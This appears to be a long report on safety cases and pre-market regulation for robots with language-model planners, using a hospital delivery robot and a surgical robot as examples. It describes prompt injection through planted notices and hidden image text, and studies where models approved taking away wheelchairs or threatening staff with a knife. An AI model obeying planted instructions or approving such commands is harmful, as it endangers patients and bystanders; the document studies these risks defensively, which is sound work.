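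How much a collision hurts depends on the stopping distance as well as the kinetic energy. If a robot hits a leg that is against a wall and loses all 2.7 joules, the average force is 135 newtons when padding compresses by 2 centimetres, but 1,350 newtons when a hard edge stops within 2 millimetres. Standards for robots that work beside people therefore limit force and pressure for different parts of the body, and allow more force in a brief bump than when a robot traps someone. These limits come largely from research on when healthy adults begin to feel pain. They are useful evidence about the blow itself, but they don't cover a frail patient who loses balance and breaks a hip on the floor.

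The speed limit also does little to prevent crushing. If the robot pins somebody against a wall, its motors can keep pushing after the first gentle contact. With good grip on the floor (a friction coefficient of 0.6) and strong enough motors, it could push with about 350 newtons at any speed limit. It needs a bumper that stops the motors and then releases the pressure, because locked wheels would keep the person trapped.

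The robot can do more harm on stairs, where dropping a single 17-centimetre step releases about 100 joules and falling a full storey of 3 metres releases nearly 1,800, more than 600 times the energy of its normal movement. Other injuries have little to do with motion. The table gives examples of controls that do not rely on the planner, and the evidence a hospital might ask for.

| Harm | Control | Evidence |
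|---|---|---|
| Crushing against a wall or bed | Bumper that stops the motors and releases pressure | Force measurements with a trapped dummy |
| Fall down stairs | Edge sensor on the safety controller, and a physical barrier | Tests with a full load at every edge the robot could reach |
| Patient knocked off balance | Stop before contact, using the robot's own scanner | Tests with dummies, walking frames and blind corners |
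| Scald from soup or tea | Closed compartment and a limit on temperature | Sudden stops and tilts with full containers |
| Wrong medicine | Drawer that opens only if the medicine's label matches the patient's wristband | Deliberate mismatches, and checks of how staff use the drawer |
| Late medicine | Alarm for an overdue delivery, and a person who can take over | Timed drills with the whole fleet stopped |

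The earlier threat table would add many more entries. Some of these controls depend on people. A nurse who finds the wristband scanner slow may keep a spare wristband on the medicine trolley, and the drawer will then open for the wrong patient. The maker therefore needs an operational argument, with evidence from working wards, that staff use the scanner properly.

### Putting the two arguments together

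If injections succeed no more than 0.1% of the time, the top claim holds as long as fewer than about 1 in 3,650 successful injections causes a serious injury. If an attacker finds a notice that works 30% of the time, the share of successful injections that cause serious injury has to be below 1 in 1.1 million. The safeguards would need to be 300 times more reliable, even though neither they nor the robot had changed.

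It is therefore safer to assume that every attempt succeeds and require the limited-harm argument to support the top claim on its own. For the claim to hold, fewer than 1 in 3.65 million successful attempts can cause a serious injury. Collision tests can't establish such a low rate directly, for the same reason that 3,000 notices couldn't. But engineers can estimate how often brakes, bumpers and sensors fail, as they can for wheel bearings. They can also combine controls so that an injury requires several to fail at once. This reasoning doesn't hold if a single fault or intruder can disable several controls together.

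The maker might well find that it can support the claim for collisions but not for medicines, because a few nurses with spare wristbands would be enough to invalidate it. It could then redesign the drawer or limit the first robots to carrying meals and linen. A safety case that leads to such a restriction is useful, even though the maker didn't get the claim it wanted.

Evidence that injections rarely succeed is still valuable, because fewer successful injections mean fewer late deliveries and fewer occasions when the physical safeguards have to work. But the maker shouldn't use this evidence to justify leaving out a bumper.

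### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, but *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that 40% of the risks in that safety case remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

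*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes an inquiry's findings that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Robot makers could easily make the same assumption as long as nobody has recorded an injury from an injected instruction.

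Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticises safety cases more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), where she defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, people writing such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. A robot maker that needs 3,000 failed attacks has an incentive to choose weak ones.

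Hawkins lists two related criticisms. Makers may write the safety case after finishing the design, too late to influence the product, or only to satisfy a rule. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the result a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

Unstated assumptions are another weakness. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson writes that safety work is often not cost-effective, partly because people assume that systems stay the same throughout their lifetime. This assumption would be particularly bad for the delivery robot, because its planner, the notices on the walls and its attackers' skill can all change within months.

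### How strong are these objections?

Critics and defenders of safety cases disagree less than they seem to. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in writing them. Hardly any of the Nimrod's crews and engineers knew that its safety case existed. For the delivery robot, the writers should include nurses, porters and cleaners. A cleaner will know something that a software engineer may not, which is that people move wet-floor signs around.

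The dispute about results is sharper. Leveson wrote that some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support the statement. Wilkinson is not neutral, because he helped develop and enforce the British offshore rules, but the burden of proof was on Leveson.

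They agree that few rigorous studies exist. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from everything else a company does. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of the British system that found good support for one benefit, that companies became better at identifying and controlling hazards. Some had never examined their operations so systematically. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject the criticism that makers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

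This modest support gives a hospital reason to expect that a good safety case will uncover dangers the maker missed, but not that a robot with a safety case will injure fewer people than one without.

### Writing down the doubts

To counter confirmation bias, Hawkins has writers search for reasons why each claim might be false and record what they find. He distinguishes evidence against a claim from evidence that the argument for it is weak. A log that shows the delivery robot moving at 0.8 metres per second beside a patient contradicts the claim about its speed. The discovery that one program wrote all 3,000 test notices weakens the argument that injections don't often succeed, though it doesn't show that they do.

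In Hawkins's insulin-pump example, the writer notices that the hazard list omits allergic reactions, which earlier pumps had caused. The writer adds a claim about allergies and a way for users to report other hazards. The writer also asks whether a patient might modify the pump, and responds with tests showing that it is tamper-proof.

The writer of a safety case can respond to a doubt by disproving it, changing the product or the argument, giving reasons for confidence in the evidence, setting requirements for staff, or monitoring the product in use. Because staff might carry open cups on the delivery robot's flat top, the design should change, for example by adding a sloping lid. Testers might also have chosen weak notices, so the writer should justify confidence in the tests by explaining who wrote the notices and what they knew.

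Hawkins advises keeping a record of doubts even after the writer has answered them. The record shows later readers why the robot has a sloping lid, which makes somebody less likely to remove the lid to save money.

### Independent challenge

A maker that looks for doubts about its own robot may still judge it too leniently. Wilkinson argues that a capable regulator has to challenge the safety case rigorously, as British and Australian regulators do for offshore platforms. No US regulator has this job for a robot that carries trays, so the hospital, or several hospitals together, would have to pay for a reviewer.

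One good method is to have the reviewer write a countercase, which is a safety case for the opposite claim. For the delivery robot, the claim would be that injected instructions can cause serious injury on the general wards. The reviewer would get a robot, access to the planner, and time to develop new attacks. A reviewer who has to prove the robot is dangerous may also be biased, but in the opposite direction from the maker.

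The reviewer should examine the robot as well as the documents. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. He also warned that large diagrams of claims and evidence can give false comfort because they are so complex. A reviewer may learn more from a day of trying to make the robot pin a dummy against a hospital bed than from a day of checking that every box in a diagram is connected.

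### Monitoring that can overturn a claim

Before the robots go into service, the maker should decide which observations would make it withdraw a claim. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain each one away. For the speed claim, a single confirmed reading above 0.3 metres per second near a person should be enough.

The rare-success argument needs a statistical trigger for action. The safety controller can record every time it refuses a request from the planner, such as a request to speed up near a patient, and staff can investigate whether planted text was the cause. Suppose the fleet faces 1,000 attempts a day and 0.1% succeed. If successes are independent, the probability of five or more in one day is about 0.4%. Five confirmed cases in a day would be strong evidence that one of the argument's assumptions is wrong. The planner might be easier to mislead than the tests suggested, or people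 might be attacking the robots more often, but the maker would not need to know which before acting.

Counting these refusals reveals successful injections that injured nobody. A maker that counted only injuries could go years without learning that the planner was following planted notices every day. But the count will miss attacks that stay within the robot's limits, such as one that sends medicine to the wrong ward at a safe speed.

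Changes to the product can also invalidate a claim. If the supplier replaces the planner, the maker has to repeat the 3,000 attempts because the earlier results no longer apply. The measurements of the bumper and the speed controller remain valid as long as the hardware, its settings and the robot's load stay the same. The hospital can keep using the robots while testers examine the new planner if the limited-harm argument is enough by itself to support the top claim. If the case depends on the planner's resistance to injection, the robots should stay parked until the tests are finished.

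## The limits of pre-market review

FDA must review a surgical robot before it can be sold, but a hospital that wants an independent challenge to the safety case for its delivery robot has to arrange and pay for one itself. Pre-market review is an obvious model for other robots that can injure people. How much it could do about prompt injection depends on what reviewers see and whether any test before sale can cover attacks written in ordinary language.

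### What the reviewer receives

FDA's reviewers work mainly from documents. The table summarises the documents FDA asks for in its February 2026 guidance and adds what each might cover for a surgical robot with a language-model planner.

| Document | What FDA asks for | For the surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and risk assessment | Assumptions, threats, controls, and the risk before and after each control | Text and speech in the operating theatre |
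| Architecture views | Every connection, and what an attack through it could do | The path from camera to planner to arm |
| Penetration test report | Who tested, how independent they were, for how long, by what methods, and what they found | How many planted instructions the testers tried, and whether they adapted them |
| Known vulnerabilities | How the maker found each one, its risk and its control | Injections that researchers have reported |
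| Unresolved faults | Whether an attacker could exploit a fault that seems harmless in normal use | Labels that the planner sometimes misreads |
| Labelling | How to set up, update and eventually dispose of the device securely | Which sources of text the hospital should restrict |
| Management plan | Who watches for new flaws, how often testers return and how quickly patches arrive | When testers attack the planner again |

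If outside testers attacked the device, FDA wants their original report and the maker's reasons for leaving any finding unfixed. It also expects makers to design out every flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities already used in attacks. Riskier devices need more documentation. A device whose only connection is a USB port may need just one architecture view of most types, while a robot with wireless links and a cloud-hosted planner would need many.

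Makers don't have to submit source code, and reviewers don't normally attack the device themselves, so reviewers depend heavily on the maker to think of possible attacks. If the threat model for the surgical robot leaves out text in the operating theatre, the test report will probably leave it out too, and the reviewer will have to notice the omission.

### Reasonable assurance and refusal

The legal standard is "reasonable assurance", which is much less than proof. Under FDA's regulations, a device meets this standard for safety when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. Section 524B applies the same phrase to security, which FDA considers when deciding whether a device is safe and effective. In its guidance, FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure.

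Neither the statute nor the guidance sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. A maker that reported one dangerous arm movement in 1,000 injection attempts could not tell from either document whether this was good enough. The reviewer has to judge whether the maker has identified the threats, controlled each one and shown that the controls work. That judgment is fairly easy when the problem is a missing password, because the maker can add one. It is harder for a planner, because every known way of training it to resist injection still lets some attacks through.

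The 510(k) route requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an older one, but matching the older device's security may not be enough if a new threat has appeared since. In FDA's example, a maker applies to sell alarm software for a central nursing station, but the software lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. FDA may ask for more performance data. If the data are inadequate, FDA would probably find the software "not substantially equivalent", because staff need accurate alarms to monitor their patients. The maker then can't sell the software unless it submits a better application or succeeds by another route.

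By the same logic, FDA could refuse a surgical robot whose planner followed instructions planted in text, even though no rule mentions such attacks, but only if a reviewer knew to ask about them. Reviewers do seem to be asking more about AI. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in security questions about AI devices, on subjects such as data poisoning, and says the depth of the questions often surprises companies whose products don't connect to the internet.

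### Three evaluations of the system

In *Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US*, Ostermann, Mathias and colleagues (2025) examined whether official guidance is good enough. They compared the FDA's September 2023 guidance and its European equivalent, written by a group of experts from EU member states, with a checklist of 73 security requirements they had drawn from international standards and other recognised sources. They then checked whether each document called for measures that would have dealt with ten important vulnerabilities in medical devices.

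FDA's guidance covered all ten, and the European guidance explicitly covered seven. The other three involved credentials built into the software, such as a secret key that the owner can't change. The European guidance forbids built-in passwords but doesn't mention other credentials.

Both documents covered the ten most common types of weakness less well. FDA's guidance dealt with three of them only by implication, and the European guidance with five. Both dealt only by implication with improper input validation, where software accepts data without checking it properly. This is probably the conventional weakness that most resembles prompt injection.

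These results are better evidence about the advice than about review. Ostermann and colleagues matched flaws to passages of text and did not observe what happened when makers followed the advice. Some of the flaws were older than both documents, and the researchers acknowledge that a test based on known flaws provides little evidence about new ones. They also point out that careful developers could easily avoid built-in credentials, yet devices on the market still have them. Better guidance won't help much if makers don't follow it and reviewers don't notice.

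An earlier study, *Cybersecurity features of digital medical devices* (Stern, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), searched the public summaries of devices that FDA cleared or approved from 2002 to 2016 for cybersecurity content. Among devices with software, an average of 1.4% of summaries had any in the first decade, and 5.5% did in 2015 and 2016. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* reports that the share reached 22.2% for non-specialty devices but was zero in several specialties, including surgery.

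Because the share was low, hospitals could seldom compare the security of two products before buying one. The devices weren't necessarily insecure, since a maker may have given FDA details that never reached the summary. The share rose after FDA's first guidance in 2014, but publicity about Hospira's pumps may also have contributed.

In 2018, the health department's inspector general examined FDA reviewers' procedures in a report separate from its audit of the agency's work after sale. It found that reviewers considered known threats and asked for more information when they needed it. However, the checklists FDA used to turn away incomplete applications did not include security, and the template that guided reviewers did not list it as a distinct element. The inspector general recommended adding it to both and making more use of meetings with makers before they apply, and FDA agreed. Since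 October 2023, FDA has also been able to refuse cyber device applications that lack the information required by section 524B.

None of these evaluations compares the number of serious flaws in devices reviewed under the old rules with the number in devices reviewed under the new ones. That comparison would be the most useful evidence for a robot regulator. Recalls show that some flaws got past reviewers, but not how many the reviewers caught.

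### What changes after the review

Section 524B applies to applications submitted from 29 March 2023. A maker that got clearance before then can keep selling the same design until it makes a change that requires a new application. If hospitals replace their equipment evenly over 15 years, only about a quarter of the devices in use in December 2026 would have been sold since March 2023. Even fewer would have gone through the new review, because makers still sell older designs.

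Hospitals also change after a device is reviewed. FDA asks makers to plan for the worst setting they can expect, such as the least secure network, but accepts that they may not be able to foresee every setting. Even a small change can matter for a robot that reads. A reviewer might approve the delivery robot for wards with printed signs, and a year later the hospital might install screens that show messages from patients' families. More people could then put text in front of the robot, even though the robot and the network had not changed.

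Attacks also improve. The WannaCry ransomware, which affected medical devices and hospital computers in 2017, used a technique that had become public only a month earlier, so a reviewer in 2015 could not have asked for a test against it. Planners have the same problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, resisted attacks on far fewer tasks when the attacker was a newer model.

### Inputs that nobody can list

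Testers can try only a finite number of attacks on any product, but with conventional software that can be enough to cover every kind of input. An infusion pump that accepts rates from 0.1 to 999.9 millilitres an hour in steps of 0.1 has 9,999 possible settings, and a program can try them all. Three such fields would have about a trillion combinations, but testers could still sort them into groups that the software treats alike, such as every rate above the hard limit, and try a few from each. They could also read the code to check that they had sorted them correctly.

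A ten-word notice made from 1,000 common words could have

1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰

different wordings. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 30 trillion years. Most of the wordings are nonsense, but testers can't safely skip these, because automated searches sometimes find meaningless strings that work. The figure also leaves out other languages, the layout of the notice and everything else in the camera's view.

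Nobody knows how to sort the notices into groups that a planner treats alike. This is a greater difficulty than the number of notices, since few testers would try a trillion pump settings either. Two notices with the same purpose can have opposite effects, as Dorzhiev found with Llama-3-8B. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that generative AI may also give different outputs for similar prompts, so testers would need to repeat each attempt.

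In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA warned that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual kind of testing (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). In slides on the same subject, FDA also notes that open-ended inputs make it hard to define what a product is for.

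The discussion paper proposes assessing such devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. According to Digital Health Insights, the reasoning is that a device, like a medical student, can't be tested on every clinical situation. A device would first take standardised tests. Depending on the risk, it might then work on past patients' data, run silently alongside normal care, be tested with actors playing patients, or go through a clinical study.

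Comparing a planner's review to a doctor's exam works better for ordinary errors than for attacks. An exam samples the kinds of case a doctor is likely to meet, so a doctor who gets 99% right should make few mistakes in practice. But if one notice in 100 makes a robot's planner speed up near people, an attacker can search for one such notice and post it every day. Every robot with that planner may fail on the same notice, whereas doctors are unlikely to all make the same mistake. An exam for planners therefore needs examiners who search for failures and a score that depends on the worst ones they find.

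The test questions would also have to stay secret. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA's paper warns that public tests can be contaminated when their questions end up in a model's training data. A robot's planner could pass a published injection test by learning its wordings, and attackers could read it to see which wordings to avoid.

Lenz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Pass marks should come from a product's design requirements, but FDA's paper doesn't discuss how makers should write these requirements for a device whose outputs vary. For the surgical robot, "must not move the arm outside the marked area" is precise enough to test, but "must resist planted instructions" is too vague.

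### Prompt injection in FDA's documents

FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance does not mention prompt injection and refers to AI only in passing. Some of its general advice still applies, such as its call for tests with unexpected inputs and deliberate misuse. FDA paid more attention to AI in a January 2025 draft guidance, which National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* describes as a supplement to the general cybersecurity guidance. The threats in that draft include "model evasion", in which someone crafts an input to deceive a model. Many prompt injections would fit this description.

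The August 2026 discussion paper does name prompt injection. According to Innolitics, it proposes ten things that standardised tests could measure, and prompt injection falls under the second, whether a device stays within its intended scope. A device that refused too many legitimate requests would also do badly on this measure. If the same measure were applied to robots, a planner that ignored every sign would do badly too. Another of the ten concerns AI agents, and includes whether they stop for human approval before an action that can't be undone.

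FDA's discussion paper has no legal force. The agency says it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether FDA has the legal authority to act on these ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that a formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

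FDA may move faster this time. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, include a draft guidance on generative AI. FDA also plans to finish two existing drafts, one from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices and one from late September 2026 on applications for surgical robots. A surgical robot with a language-model planner could fall under all three guidances. Unless FDA coordinates how they address prompt injection, it could leave the subject out of each one on the assumption that another covers it.

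### Hidden text in a medical image

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attempted attacks on the general-purpose models Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. The researchers placed instructions in medical images, some in lettering that a person would not readily notice, and asked the models to interpret the images. One aim was to make a model overlook a visible liver tumour. The researchers found that all four models were vulnerable.

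These models were not approved medical devices, so the study doesn't show that a review failed. But a review under the February 2026 guidance could miss the flaw in a product built on one of them. Checks on an image's source would stop someone from adding text to the image as it crossed the network, but not before the hospital's system signed it. Format checks would find nothing wrong because the image is a valid file, and tests with malformed files might miss the problem for the same reason. A penetration tester could find the flaw quickly if they knew about prompt injection, but otherwise the product could pass.

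Reviewers could still limit the harm by considering which decisions the product is allowed to make. A missed tumour could delay cancer treatment if the software chooses which scans a radiologist sees, whereas if a radiologist reads every scan anyway, the same failure means the loss of a second opinion. FDA's discussion paper follows this approach, rating each function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error could be.

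FDA has already cleared at least one product that restricts its language model. Innolitics describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Reviewers can check that protocol by conventional methods, regardless of what anyone types. They could check a robot's speed controller in a similar way if it were separate from the language model.

### What robots face before sale

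The United States has no general system of pre-market approval for robots, so a robot that isn't a medical device may reach buyers without any review of its planner. The delivery robot's radio still needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates interference, and workplace rules may require a recognised laboratory to certify its electrical safety. FDA can't simply extend its own system to such robots, because its authority over software covers only functions that meet the legal definition of a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

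The European Union does have general rules in its new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. Where the risks call for it, control systems will have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. Posting a misleading notice seems to count as such an attempt, although the drafters may have been thinking of hackers. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to operate with some autonomy will also have to stay within their defined task and movement space. A robot subject to this rule would have to stay out of a forbidden ward even if it read a sign directing it to enter.

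For most machines, the maker checks compliance itself. An outside body has to take part only for certain categories, including machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. A maker that follows good practice by keeping the planner separate from the robot's safety functions may therefore avoid any outside examination of the planner. This is reasonable if the safety controller keeps the planner's mistakes from causing harm, but for a robot that carries trays, no independent body has to confirm that it does.

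The EU's AI Act may leave a similar gap. It requires high-risk AI to be protected against inputs designed to make a model err. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other safety laws. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A planner with no safety function might therefore not count as high-risk.

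International standards supply more detail. They are usually voluntary, but makers can use them to show that they meet legal requirements.

| Standard | Robots covered | Relevance to injection |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installations | Requires attention to security where it affects safety |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, including some that help people move | Covers a robot's incorrect decisions, but predates language-model planners |
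| ISO 25785-1, on which work began in 2025 | Industrial robots that have to balance, including humanoids | Addresses stability, since cutting the power can make the robot fall |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots | Addresses general product safety |

None of these standards appears to require a test with planted instructions, but they still help with physical safety. Without a recognised way to test how a humanoid falls, for example, a hospital can't tell whether an emergency stop would protect a nearby patient or drop the robot on them.

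### The case for certification

Some researchers want robots to face much stricter checks. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) describes a study with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham. Every model tested failed critical safety checks. The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and several approved of a robot threatening office staff with a kitchen knife.

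The researchers call for the immediate introduction of independent safety certification, as in aviation or medicine. Rumaisa Azeem, a co-author, argues that an AI system that directs a robot among vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug.

The experiments concern harmful instructions given to the robots in everyday scenarios, so they are better evidence about misuse than about planted text. The comparison with medicine is also unclear, because a new drug normally needs clinical trials, while many devices get 510(k) clearance without any. A robot that lifts patients might need a clinical trial, but one that carries trays probably doesn't.

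The best argument for certification is that many dangerous flaws are easy to find. An examiner wouldn't need to solve prompt injection to discover that a robot has a built-in attack skill, shares one set of credentials with every other unit or has no separate speed cap. A hospital may lack the staff to check for these flaws. The patients and visitors whom the robot might hit didn't choose it, so the maker's wish to please its customers doesn't fully protect them.

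### Cost, delay and false assurance

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers get clearance, argues that the cost of pre-market evidence can bankrupt a company, and that the evidence covers only one version of a model at one time. It has campaigned for lighter requirements before sale and more monitoring afterwards. The American Hospital Association has told FDA that the current regulatory structure may slow the adoption of AI and raise costs for vendors and hospitals, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. CTA, a trade association for technology companies, has warned FDA that rules designed for physical devices could delay rapid safety updates. However, these objections concern medical AI, much of which cannot physically collide with a person.

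Delaying a fix for review could be dangerous. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer questions. In the earlier example, one notice made a hospital's 20 delivery robots speed up 240 times a day. If the maker had to wait 90 days for permission to install a fix, and the hospital kept the robots running, they would speed up another 21,600 times. Certifiers should therefore let makers restrict a robot immediately, and should agree with them in advance on which updates they can install without a new review.

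FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitor their products more closely afterwards. Lenz points out that FDA has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. For software that drafts reports, regular checks by clinicians could reveal a problem while it is still minor, but with a robot, the first sign could be a patient's broken hip. More uncertainty about how often a planner resists injection may be acceptable if somebody has already confirmed that the robot can't hit anyone hard, but more uncertainty about the speed cap itself would not be.

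A certificate could also make people less careful. A hospital that sees "certified against prompt injection" on a robot may let visitors post notices where it would otherwise have restricted them, even though the robot has only withstood particular testers on particular dates. A narrower claim, such as "cannot exceed 0.3 metres per second near people, whatever the planner requests", would mislead fewer people because it should remain true as long as the speed controller and its sensors work properly and its settings remain correct.

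The certificate should also apply to the complete robot, because the same planner could be harmless in a slow tray carrier and dangerous in a machine that lifts patients. Covington reports that FDA similarly wants device makers to evaluate the finished device and not just the foundation model inside it. The certificate could have two parts. The part on physical limits could last until the hardware or its settings changed, while the part on the planner would expire after a few months or whenever the supplier changed the model. If the planner's part expired, the robot could keep working under tighter limits until examiners retested it.
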